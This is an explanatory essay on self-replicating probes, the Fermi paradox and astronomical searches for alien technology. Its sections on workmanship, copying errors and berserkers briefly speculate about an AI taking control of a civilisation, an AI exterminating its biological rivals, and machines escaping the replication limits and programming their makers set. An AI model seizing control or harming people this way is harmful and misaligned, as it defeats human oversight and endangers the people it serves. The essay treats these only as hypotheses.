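In June 2026, Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* reported on a new calculation of this kind. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, gives every galaxy the same small chance per year of launching something that spreads by itself and prevents observers like us from arising wherever it goes. It need not be a self-replicating probe. Each launch produces a sphere that grows at a constant speed. The fraction of galaxies that these spheres have reached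 is

f = 1 − e⁻ˣ

If the universe were not expanding, and most galaxies were filled from outside, x would be approximately

x = (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴

Here n is the number of galaxies in a given volume, λ is each galaxy's yearly chance of a launch, u is the speed of spreading, and T is the time since launches became possible. Kipping used a computer to solve the equations for an expanding universe.

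Self-replicating machines spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half of all galaxies by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them, assuming launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If launches became possible only after 7.3 billion years, one galaxy in 240,000 would be needed. At nearly the speed of light, with the earlier start, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would raise the filled share from half to 99.9 per cent.

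Hanson and colleagues also estimated about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies, but Kipping's model doesn't depend on hard steps in evolution. It also doesn't test whether the machines would work. At the density of galaxies he uses, neighbouring galaxies are typically around 10 million light years apart. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have to survive about 100 million years before it could find materials for repairs. In our example within the Milky Way, it would need to last only 500 years between stops. Machines that could fill a galaxy might therefore be unable to reach another.

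### Dust and braking

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design, but both matter much less at the speeds needed to cross a single galaxy.

A rocket that brakes from speed v must start with

m₀/m₁ = exp[(c/w) × artanh(v/c)]

times the mass it will have when it stops, where w is the effective speed of its exhaust and c is the speed of light. For a fission rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg take w to be about 4 per cent of the speed of light. Braking from half the speed of light then requires a starting mass about a million times the final mass. From 10 per cent of the speed of light, the ratio is about 12. From 1 per cent, it is only 1.3.

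If the rocket turned half as much of its fuel into useful energy, the ratio at half the speed of light would rise from one million to more than 300 million. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, it would rise only from about 12 to 36. A probe might also slow down by pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, but Armstrong and Sandberg left this out because they wanted to use conventional rockets.

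Dust is dangerous because even a tiny grain carries a great deal of energy at high speed. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit with the energy of an exploding hand grenade. At 10 per cent, a grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier to do the same damage, and at 1 per cent about 120,000 times heavier.

The probes in *Eternity in six hours* have no shields. Armstrong and Sandberg assume each could fold up to expose only one square centimetre to the dust and could survive a grenade blast. For one probe to reach the most distant galaxies, about 31 would have to set out at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40, but the number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, it would be about 700 trillion.

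There is much more dust inside galaxies than between them, so Armstrong and Sandberg thought it might be impossible to launch the fastest probes directly from the Sun. They suggested building launch sites several thousand light years outside the Milky Way. A slower probe could instead carry a shield, such as the 50 tonnes of beryllium on Freitas's probe. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, braking and dust look manageable, and the main uncertainty is whether the probe could build a complete copy of itself.

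### How close we are in 2026

Ellery's *Self replicating probes in SETI* calls self-replication technology "under development and imminent", and describes a way to 3D-print the circuits of a neural network from materials found in space. Ellery suggests that self-replication may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to become practical within about 50 years. He doubts that today's language models could run a self-replicating probe, because they have no direct experience of the physical world. He favours combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

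Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, even on Earth, so calling such machines "imminent" seems too strong. Inventors have built simple devices that copy themselves from specially prepared parts. A method for printing circuits would help with one of the hardest steps, but a self-replicating factory would also have to produce the materials, make the printer, assemble the other machines and repair them without human help.

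Companies are planning orbital computing projects that could eventually contribute to this. In March 2026, as Ivliev recounts, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip factory in Austin, Texas. They aim to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times the world's rate of AI chip production at the time, and to send about 80 per cent of them into orbit. SpaceX's first data-centre satellite is designed to supply an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing. At that power, one terawatt would require more than eight million satellites, over eight times as many as in the company's planned constellation. Google and Blue Origin have also announced orbital computing projects.

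These are still only plans. In *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Tomaswick (2026) calls data centres in space tentative steps and judges that industry that can extend itself beyond Earth is still far out of reach.

SpaceX hopes to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon and to launch satellites from there with an electromagnetic gun. That would be a large step towards NASA's lunar factory, because panels and radiators make up much of a satellite's bulk. But the chips would still come from Texas, so the factory on the Moon could not copy itself even if the whole plan succeeded.

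## Whether the copies would keep spreading

Sagan and Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that wise civilisations would not build self-replicating probes, because the probes would endanger their makers as well as everyone else. A faulty copy might destroy the planet that launched it, or ignore the limit on its reproduction and turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) compares this unchecked reproduction to a cancer.

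They also had a reason to expect no exceptions. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) quotes their argument that aggressive civilisations do not survive long after inventing weapons that could destroy them, and that those that last must have become peaceful, down to every state and individual.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that civilisations are ever that united. Once technology is advanced enough, a few people could build a banned probe, and one launch would be enough to start an expansion. Nuclear weapons would also remove only aggressive civilisations. A peaceful, exploring civilisation could survive their invention and still launch a probe because it was too confident in the safeguards.

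Tipler accepted that copying errors were a danger, but thought engineers could design probes so that any altered copy would not work. Wiley supports him by comparing probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. If 40 per cent of people do, and each replication is as risky as a cell division, the chance that filling the galaxy would produce a runaway probe is about 4 in a million.

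But Wiley counts only the copies needed to reach each star once. If the machines at every star replaced themselves every 1,000 years for a billion years, they would make 10¹⁷ copies, which is ten times the number of cell divisions in a human body. Ivliev expects a strategic AI to take the danger seriously and allow only slow replication that it can audit, but these limits would work only while the copies obeyed them.

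### Selection at the frontier

Suppose a civilisation's probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, stop every 5 light years, and spend 500 years building copies at each stop. A small change in one copy cuts the building time to 400 years, and that copy's descendants inherit the change. Each hop takes them 900 years instead of 1,000. After 100,000 years they are 556 light years from home, while the original kind has travelled 500. The altered probes therefore occupy every star at the frontier before the originals arrive.

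If the designers programmed the probes to stop after 100 generations, a copy that lost the instruction would carry on, and all probes after the 100th generation would descend from copies like it. This kind of selection happens whenever copies differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates as a result. It can happen even without copying errors if the machines can redesign themselves, because they can change their own plans to suit each new planetary system.

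Hanson worked out where this process leads if colonies vary in their values and are free to act on them, nobody can enforce ownership of unclaimed stars, and the expansion has continued for a long time. The colonists could be biological or artificial. At the leading edge, on average only one of all the "seeds" that a colony launches survives to found another colony. If two survived, some colonists could give up part of that growth to leave sooner or fly farther, and they would pull ahead. The frontier becomes stable only when colonists have no more growth to give up for speed.

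Such colonists would put enormous effort into making their seeds tough. Suppose every light year of a journey is equally dangerous and only one seed in a trillion survives. Halving the danger would raise the survival rate to one in a million, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

Hanson's model also allows for a star like ours, with no visible colonists around it, inside a colonised region. Only a few colonists stay behind the frontier, and they are in a hurry to catch up with it, so they don't start slow projects that we could see from far away. The model also predicts a wall of colonisation somewhere in the distance and a shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth. Hanson left open whether this fits what astronomers see. One difficulty is that the abandoned systems would still have plenty of energy and rock. Any colonists content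 to use them would have little competition, and over billions of years they should become common.

The strength of selection depends on how the colonists travel and organise themselves. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. A civilisation that sent probes directly to distant targets would go through far fewer generations. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour.

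The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a hypothetical race between "Locusts", who care only about expanding as fast as possible, and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people. The Locusts' advantage might be small, because the Eudaimonians could launch their next probes before building their societies. Selection favours fast launches but has much less influence on what happens at a star after the probes have left.

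### Errors in the instructions

Copying errors might also stop an expansion altogether. If a probe has L bits of instructions and miscopies each bit with probability ε, the chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − ε)ᴸ ≈ e^(−εL)

Suppose that each probe builds two copies and that any error is fatal. The probes will multiply only if more than half of the copies are perfect, which means that

ε < ln 2 / L

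Freitas's probe has about 9 trillion bits of instructions, so it could tolerate no more than one error in every 13 trillion bits. A probe with a thousandth of the instructions could tolerate a thousand times the error rate.

Error checking makes this standard much easier to meet. If the probe stores three copies of its instructions and takes a majority vote on each bit, a mistake gets through only when at least two copies have the same bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3ε². The table shows the results for Freitas's probe and for the 20,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy in hops of 5 light years.

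| Chance of miscopying a bit | Perfect copies without checking | Chance of any error in 20,000 generations, with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trillion | 91% | 1 in 19 billion |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 41% | 1 in 190 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.01% | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | practically none | 42% |

Voting with five copies would make even the bottom row safe. These figures assume that faults occur independently in each copy, so they don't cover a flaw in the checking system.

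Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, recommends error-correcting codes, which need less memory than whole extra copies of the data. The Golay code, for example, stores 12 bits of data as 23 bits and can repair any three errors. Ellery thinks such codes could prevent evolution completely and also limit how many times a probe's descendants may copy themselves.

The probes would need to stay unchanged for 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy, assuming Ellery's figures of a tenth of the speed of light and 100 years per hop. Ellery calculates that they would need to do so for only 24, because if each probe built two others there would by then be more than 400 billion, but this ignores the distance they have to travel. Good error-correcting codes could keep the copies unchanged for 10,000 generations too.

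Codes offer less protection if the machines can redesign themselves. Ellery argues that a probe could escape its programming only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. To guard against this, Ellery suggests storing the probe's control system in read-only memory. But Ellery also wants probes to adapt to unfamiliar planetary systems, which implies some ability to learn or evolve. A code can detect changes to the original instructions, but not changes in how a machine interprets them after it has learned a great deal.

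### Errors in the workmanship

Even if probes copied their instructions perfectly, each generation could work a little worse than the one before. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy.

Kowald takes the idea from ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, including the proteins of new ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above a certain accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, and living cells normally stay above that threshold.

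In Kowald's model, each probe works only q times as well as its parent, so after n generations its performance is

S = qⁿ

Building a copy takes longer as S falls, and becomes impossible when S reaches 10 per cent. In his example, each generation loses 5 per cent and the probes stop every 5 light years. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100, and they never get beyond 225. The same formula gives the limit for smaller losses:

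| Loss per generation | Generations before copying stops | Farthest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 229 | 1,100 light years |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 12,000 light years |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 115,000 light years |

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid this decline. He argues that they would have no reason to, because they would live for a few thousand years at most and want results within their lifetimes. Simpler probes with fewer quality checks would copy themselves faster. Even without the decline, probes would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, long after everyone who launched them had died.

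This is an argument about motives, so it fails if even one civilisation cares about the distant future. It also assumes biological builders, but an AI that had taken control of a civilisation might have no natural lifespan. Selection would also favour accurate copying, since the most accurate lines of probes would travel farthest. Probes able to redesign themselves could notice that their tools were getting worse and improve them, just as human engineers have used rough tools to make more precise ones. Ellery's codes protect instructions but not workmanship, so a probe would also have to measure its parts against something that doesn't wear out, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light.

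If Kowald is right, most of the galaxy would be empty of probes if civilisations are rare, but not if they are common. The galaxy's disc has the same volume as about 160,000 spheres with a radius of 225 light years. At Garrett's rate, there would be that many spheres even if only one civilisation in 300 had launched short-lived probes.

### Probes that prey on probes

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some probes might mutate into predators of other probes. A probe contains refined metal and finished parts, so taking one apart could be easier than mining an asteroid. If predators destroyed most of the other probes, we might not see any.

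Forgan tested this with equations that biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. If R is the number of prey probes around a star and P the number of predators, then

rate of change of R = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

rate of change of P = gRP − mP

Here b is how fast the prey multiply, K is how many prey the star system can support, d is how fast predators destroy prey, g is how fast predators multiply by eating prey, and m is how fast predators die. Forgan counts probes in thousands and time in millions of years. In his main example, b is 0.6, K is 20, d is 1.333, and g and m are both 1.

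The populations stop changing when R equals m/g, which gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. Without predators there would be 20,000 prey. Predation therefore removes 95 per cent of the prey but can't eliminate them, because predators starve when prey become scarce. Forgan then linked 500 stars so that probes could travel between them, and varied the growth rates, resources and traffic from star to star. Large numbers of prey survived every time, and he concluded that predation is "weak at best" as a solution to the Fermi paradox.

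*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) replies that the populations rise and fall, so we might be living at a low point. In Forgan's simplest example, each cycle lasts 8.6 million years, and his equations give a low of about 300 prey around a star. Other starting numbers would give deeper lows, and a very small population could die out by chance, which these equations don't allow for. But probes from other stars could then replace it. The 2022 paper also suggests that designers would make probes recognise mutants as their own kind, so they wouldn't eat each other, and that the original probes might prey on the predators.

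Wiley explains that predators couldn't stop the expansion at its edge because they must also pause to build copies, so they can't catch prey already moving outwards in every direction. They could keep prey out of the region beyond where the predators first arose, and could surround the prey if enough predators arose on all sides. Probes from a few other civilisations could still fill the gaps.

A galaxy full of probes that prey on other probes would not be empty of machines. If probes could redesign themselves, prey might develop defenses and predators might mine asteroids when prey ran short. Either change would leave more machines for us to notice.

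### Colonies that stop colonising

An expansion could also end without anything breaking down. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumes that colonists can travel only a limited distance between stars. Messages between stars are so slow that each colony soon develops its own culture. The colony then either sends out colonists, with probability P, or never does.

Physicists call this a percolation problem, because the same mathematics describes whether water can find a way through porous rock. The outcome depends on how P compares with a critical value, Pc:

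- If P is below Pc, every expansion eventually stops, surrounded by colonies that don't colonise.
- If P is close to Pc, very large settled regions and very large empty ones can exist together.
- If P is above Pc, the expansion can continue indefinitely but leaves small gaps.

According to Wiley, Landis thought each colony would have about five stars within reach, and gave an example with six neighbours and a P of one third. On a cubic grid with six neighbours, Pc is about 0.31, so Landis's P is very close to the critical value. That makes large empty regions likely, but we have no reason to think that real civilisations would be so close to the critical value.

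A later simulation by Hair and Hedman is evidence against large gaps. According to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), they think Earth is very unlikely to be in a gap big enough to have kept us undiscovered, because we have been broadcasting radio since the early twentieth century.

Wiley found that small changes to Landis's model remove the permanent barriers. If colonies sometimes die, colonists trapped behind them can escape through the gaps, unless colonies die so quickly that the whole civilisation disappears. If colonies can change their minds about expanding, even rarely, settlers eventually reach every star. Landis's explanation therefore depends on colonies refusing to expand for as long as the galaxy lasts.

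The model also fits machines less well than people. A probe that follows its instructions doesn't develop a culture that might lose interest in expanding. A machine that can revise its goals might lose interest, but Landis gives every new colony the same P, regardless of what its parent colony was like. If eager colonisers tend to have eager offspring, selection will raise P at the frontier.

### Stars that drift into range

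Landis's stars stay still, but real stars move past each other. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, studied how this affects settlers who can travel only a limited distance and can use only some planetary systems. The paper takes its name from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a world looks habitable but settlers can't live there. The important quantity is

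η = fρd³

where f is the fraction of systems that are suitable, ρ is the number of systems per cubic light year, and d is how far a probe can travel.

If the stars stood still, an expansion would stall when a cube as wide as the probes' range contained, on average, fewer than about 0.88 suitable systems. Near the Sun, a cube 10 light years wide contains about 2.3 systems, so probes with that range would keep spreading only if at least 38 per cent of systems were suitable. If only 10 per cent were, the probes would need a range of about 16 light years.

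Stars near the Sun move at about 30 kilometres a second relative to each other, so settlers can wait for a suitable system to come within range. If their range were 10 light years and 10 per cent of systems were suitable, the average wait would be about 140,000 years. The fastest stars would carry settlements across the galaxy in 300 million years at most, however slow the probes were.

A limited range therefore can't stop an expansion for long, but settlements might die out after it has passed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that the fraction of suitable systems with a living settlement will settle at

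X = 1 − (time between launches / lifetime of a settlement)

If each settlement launches a probe every 100,000 years and lasts a million years, 90 per cent of suitable systems are settled. If settlements last only 110,000 years, 9 per cent are. With still shorter lifetimes, settlements may survive in small clusters of neighbouring systems that resettle one another, with large empty regions between the clusters. In one such simulation, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without a settlement.

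Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues conclude that the Earth could be unsettled today even in an inhabited galaxy. But if the Earth had an 89 per cent chance of staying unsettled in each million years, independently, its chance of staying unsettled for 100 million years would be about 1 in 100,000. They answer that settlers could have come and gone long ago. The Earth's rocks would almost certainly show no sign of a 10,000-year settlement from four billion years ago.

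This explanation works better for living settlers than for machines. If machines can use the rock in nearly every system, f is close to 1 and they needn't wait for stars to drift into range. With a launch every 1,000 years and a lifetime of a million, they would occupy about 99.9 per cent of systems. The model also keeps the speed, range and lifetime of settlements constant. In practice, according to the paper that presents the model, the settlements that expanded most readily would probably dominate. Machines that could redesign themselves would have even more ways to improve.

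### Machines that hunt civilisations

In a 1983 review of explanations for the lack of alien signals and visitors, the physicist and novelist David Brin discussed "berserkers", self-replicating probes that destroy intelligent species. The name comes from science fiction stories by Fred Saberhagen. Ellery thinks error-correcting codes would prevent ordinary probes from turning into berserkers by accident, but the codes would not stop a civilisation from building berserkers on purpose. Bailey has a similar idea of an AI that exterminates its biological rivals. The berserker explanation has the advantage of not requiring all civilisations to behave alike, because one that launched berserkers could silence the rest.

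Our survival is evidence against berserkers, self-replicating machines that destroy life. They could have reached every star long ago, and oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a possible sign of life for about two billion years, so they could have destroyed our ancestors long before anyone could resist. Only civilisations that escaped attack can consider this evidence, but if attacks had long been common, few civilisations would have appeared as late as ours.

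Berserkers that wait for radio signals are harder to rule out. A berserker 9 light years away would have detected our first powerful broadcasts in about 1939. Travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take another 90 years to get here, arriving in about 2029, and one farther away would arrive later. However, machines that could copy themselves would probably have left a guard in every planetary system, and a guard in ours would have detected the first broadcasts within hours. Nothing has attacked us, which is evidence against such guards but only weak evidence against berserkers more than 9 light years away.

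Like Bailey's AI, berserkers would have spread between the stars, so we would still have to explain why we see no trace of them. If they could redesign themselves, some might give up destroying civilisations. Those that still paused to do it would fall behind, so eventually the berserkers at the frontier might destroy none.

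## What searches for alien machines have found

How easily we could see machines that had spread between the stars depends mostly on how much energy they use. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale for this in 1964:

- A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star. For the Earth, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly 9,000 times what humanity uses now.
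- A Type II civilisation uses all the light of its star. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.
- A Type III civilisation uses most of the starlight in its galaxy.

A Type II civilisation would need a Dyson sphere, which is more likely to be a swarm of separate solar collectors than a solid shell.

### Why machines give off heat

When starlight powers a factory or a computer, nearly all of the energy soon turns into heat, however efficient the machinery is. Machines that kept this heat would eventually melt, so they have to radiate energy as fast as they take it in. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) sets out a way to turn infrared brightness into limits on energy use. (The Ĝ stands for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology".) It relies on a simple budget:

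α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight that the machines collect, ε is the energy they generate in other ways, γ is their waste heat, and ν is the energy they send away in other forms, such as radio beams. Each is expressed as a fraction of the available starlight. If ε and ν are small, γ nearly equals α, and astronomers can measure the waste heat to work out how much starlight the machines use.

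A complete shell around the Sun, at 1.7 times the Earth's distance, would settle at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of a warm room. It would shine most brightly at an infrared wavelength of about 10 micrometres. Machines could make their heat harder to find by radiating it at a lower temperature, but at 30 degrees above absolute zero they would need 10,000 times the surface area.

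### Whole galaxies

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from alien technology. They used data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared light. If Hart was right that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy in a small part of the galaxy's lifetime, most galaxies should be either empty or full.

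Astronomers have searched galaxies for waste heat from alien machines and found none in which machines could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat. Only 50 galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50 per cent, and their infrared light probably has a natural source. Interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared light, and the 50 include Arp 220, a well-known dusty galaxy in the middle of a merger.

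If astronomers search N galaxies and find no civilisation that uses nearly all of its galaxy's light, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/N of galaxies contain one. For 100,000 galaxies, that limit is about three in 100,000. It doesn't cover civilisations that use less of their galaxy's light, and it is only weak evidence against machines that spread at almost the speed of light, because they would reach us soon after we could first see them.

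In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) looked for much smaller amounts of waste heat. They modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using measurements at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm of collectors would dim the starlight and add heat. Dust does this too, but it also reddens the light that gets through.

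To check the method, the researchers added the effects of simulated swarms to the real measurements. In galaxies that had largely stopped forming stars, they could detect a swarm that collected 4 or 5 per cent of the light. None of the 129 real galaxies fitted better with a swarm than without one. For the quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit was 0.3 per cent of the starlight. But 129 is a small sample, so up to 2.6 per cent of all galaxies could still have swarms that collect a quarter of their light.

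*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and gives limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent. Curtis and colleagues explain that these limits are weaker than they look because the calculation compares a typical limit on infrared brightness with the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, rather than each galaxy's own. It also leaves out galaxies whose infrared colours suggest rapid star formation or an active black hole, so it could exclude a real Type III civilisation.

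Brian Lacki searched for galaxies wrapped so completely that they radiate at only slightly above the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. According to Curtis and colleagues, Lacki found none in a catalogue that would have revealed them among about three million galaxies.

These searches are strong evidence against machines that capture most of a galaxy's light, but machines could occupy every star while using far less. If they collected a millionth of each star's light, those at a star like the Sun would have about 20 million times as much power as humanity uses now. Their combined heat would still be 3,000 times fainter than the 0.3 per cent limit. Machines might also settle mainly around small stars, which last longest but produce little of a galaxy's light.

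### Single stars

If Hart was wrong about how readily civilisations spread, the Milky Way could contain many Type II civilisations that never filled it. Griffith and colleagues describe an earlier search in which Jugaku and Nishimura found no nearly complete Dyson spheres around 545 stars within about 80 light years. Partial spheres are harder to find because much of the star's light still escapes.

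In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years for partial Dyson spheres. They combined WISE data with measurements at shorter wavelengths and picked out stars that were much too bright at 12 and 22 micrometres. They rejected young stars, which often have dust around them. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G, all of them red dwarfs. In each case, the unexplained heat made up about 7 to 17 per cent of the total light and fitted a partial sphere at 100 to 300 degrees above absolute zero.

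A distant galaxy behind the star could produce the same effect, because WISE's images are too blurred at these wavelengths to separate the two. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine candidates D and E. A Dyson sphere at the right temperature would be so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even in Webb's images. The images instead showed a separate galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. Both galaxies are billions of light years away and account for the extra heat.

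Radio astronomers had already found an active galaxy behind candidate G. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other six candidates and three later ones, H, I and J, against older images.

| Candidates | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show a galaxy |
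| G | Radio observations show an active galaxy |
| B, C | Strong evidence in older images and surveys |
| A | Suggestive evidence from a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence |
| I | No obvious sign so far |

Candidate I may look promising, but D also showed no obvious contamination in the older data, and Webb found a galaxy there anyway.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 1.2 stars in 100,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives about two cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding to their light. Applying the rate to all five million stars instead gives 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic too, because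 other checks would have removed many of the galaxies, but it shows how easily a few could get through.

Nobody has confirmed a Dyson sphere, but the search for partial spheres covered only about one in 20,000 stars in the Milky Way and would have missed machines that used a small fraction of a star's light.

### Radio and laser signals

Machines that use little energy could still reveal themselves by transmitting. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, began in 2015 with a budget of $100 million for ten years. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes its work with radio and optical telescopes around the world.

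Most radio searches look for signals that span a very narrow range of frequencies. One of the narrowest natural signals known is about 550 hertz wide, so a signal only a few hertz wide would almost certainly be artificial. Astronomers point the telescope at a star, then away from it, then back again. A signal from the star should disappear whenever the telescope points away, whereas interference from Earth often remains.

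*The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2019) reports a search of 1,327 nearby stars for radio signals between 1.10 and 3.45 gigahertz. Software picked out more than 51 million possible signals and reduced them to 6,154 groups. Astronomers inspected these and attributed all of them to interference.

This search could detect transmitters of about 10¹³ watts if they broadcast equally in all directions. A dish that concentrated its power a million times would need only 10 megawatts to look as bright, but only to an observer within its beam. Machines throughout the galaxy could send each other messages in narrow beams without any of them reaching Earth.

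The best-known candidate, BLC1, came from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It passed every test that Breakthrough Listen had at the time. Astronomers then found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that BLC1 came from human technology.

The largest current survey runs on MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, while other astronomers use the telescope for their own observations. Czech, MacMahon and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT*, report more than 1.2 million pointings since 2022, including repeat visits. The system now adds about 29,000 new stars a month and observes each for just under five minutes. At that rate, it would take about 90 years to observe all 32 million stars on its list. The paper describes the equipment and the survey's progress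 but doesn't yet give a limit on how common transmitters are.

Narrowband searches miss signals that spread their power over many frequencies, as most modern human transmissions do. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for such signals from stars within about 330 light years of Earth, using a survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. Croft found convincing radio matches for 51 of the stars. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the remaining match was with a radio source that turned out not to be at the star. A more sensitive check at the position of nearly every star found no more unexplained detections than chance would produce.

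Croft concludes that fewer than about one in 6,700 stars has a steady transmitter above a billion watts per hertz. This limit applies to apparently single stars larger than red dwarfs and excludes known natural emitters. Garrett estimates that the Earth's total radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, a million times less than Croft could typically detect, and that even a Type I civilisation's would be 1,000 times too faint.

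Breakthrough Listen has also searched for lasers. Its astronomers look for very narrow lines of colour in starlight with the Automated Planet Finder in California and the Keck telescope in Hawaii. They have also looked for brief flashes in 30 hours of new observations and 110 hours of old ones from VERITAS, a telescope array built to study gamma rays. They have not confirmed any artificial signal, but a laser beam is so narrow that we would usually have to be its target to see it.

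### Probes in the solar system

A probe in our own solar system would be far easier to detect than one at another star, but only if somebody looked in the right place. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, reject Hart and Tipler's conclusion that we are alone, arguing that we have barely begun to look for probes systematically. This is a good objection if the probes are small and inactive, but it doesn't explain why most of the material in the asteroid belt is still unused.

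Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, asked how confident we can be that no probe 1 to 10 metres across is here. If we start by thinking that a region is equally likely to contain a probe or not, and then search a share s of it without finding one, the chance that it contains none is

P = 1 / (2 − s)

They estimated that people had searched 70 to 100 per cent of the Earth closely enough, at most half of the Moon, at most a tenth of Mars, and at most a thousandth of the asteroid belt and more distant regions. The formula then gives at least 77 per cent confidence that there are no alien machines on the Earth, at most 67 per cent for the Moon and 53 per cent for Mars, and about the original 50 per cent elsewhere. The 50 per cent starting point is arbitrary, but searching a thousandth of a region would hardly change anybody's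 confidence, whatever it was beforehand.

The figure for the Moon is generous because it counts ground that a spacecraft has photographed but nobody has examined for artefacts. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can show details half a metre across. In *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, Davies and Wagner (2013) proposed searching its pictures with help from volunteers. EarthSky's *Look for alien artifacts on moon, says renowned scientist* illustrates the idea with a picture of Surveyor 6, an American lander that reached the Moon in 1967. The Sun was only 8 degrees above the horizon, so the lander cast a shadow 18 metres long, which implies a height of about 2.5 metres.

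Computer programs have since learned to pick out the Apollo 15 landing site, but Vidal and colleagues note that nobody has yet searched the whole collection systematically. Images of most other worlds are much too coarse for such a search. Spacecraft have mapped all of Mars at a resolution of about 100 metres, but only 1 per cent of it at 1 metre. The best resolution is about 250 metres for Mercury, 1 kilometre for Venus and 10 kilometres for the moons of Uranus.

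A factory that built new probes would leave a larger trace than a probe. Freitas's factory would process 61 billion tonnes of rock, or about 20 cubic kilometres. An excavation that size could show up even on the map of Mercury, although astronomers would have to distinguish it from a crater or a landslide. They could easily miss it on the moons of Uranus.

### Objects that share the Earth's orbit

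A probe sent to watch the Earth might wait in a stable orbit nearby. Since the 1980s, Freitas and others have suggested searching the Lagrange points, where the gravity of two large bodies helps keep a small object in place. Two of these points lie on the Earth's path around the Sun, 60 degrees ahead of us and 60 degrees behind.

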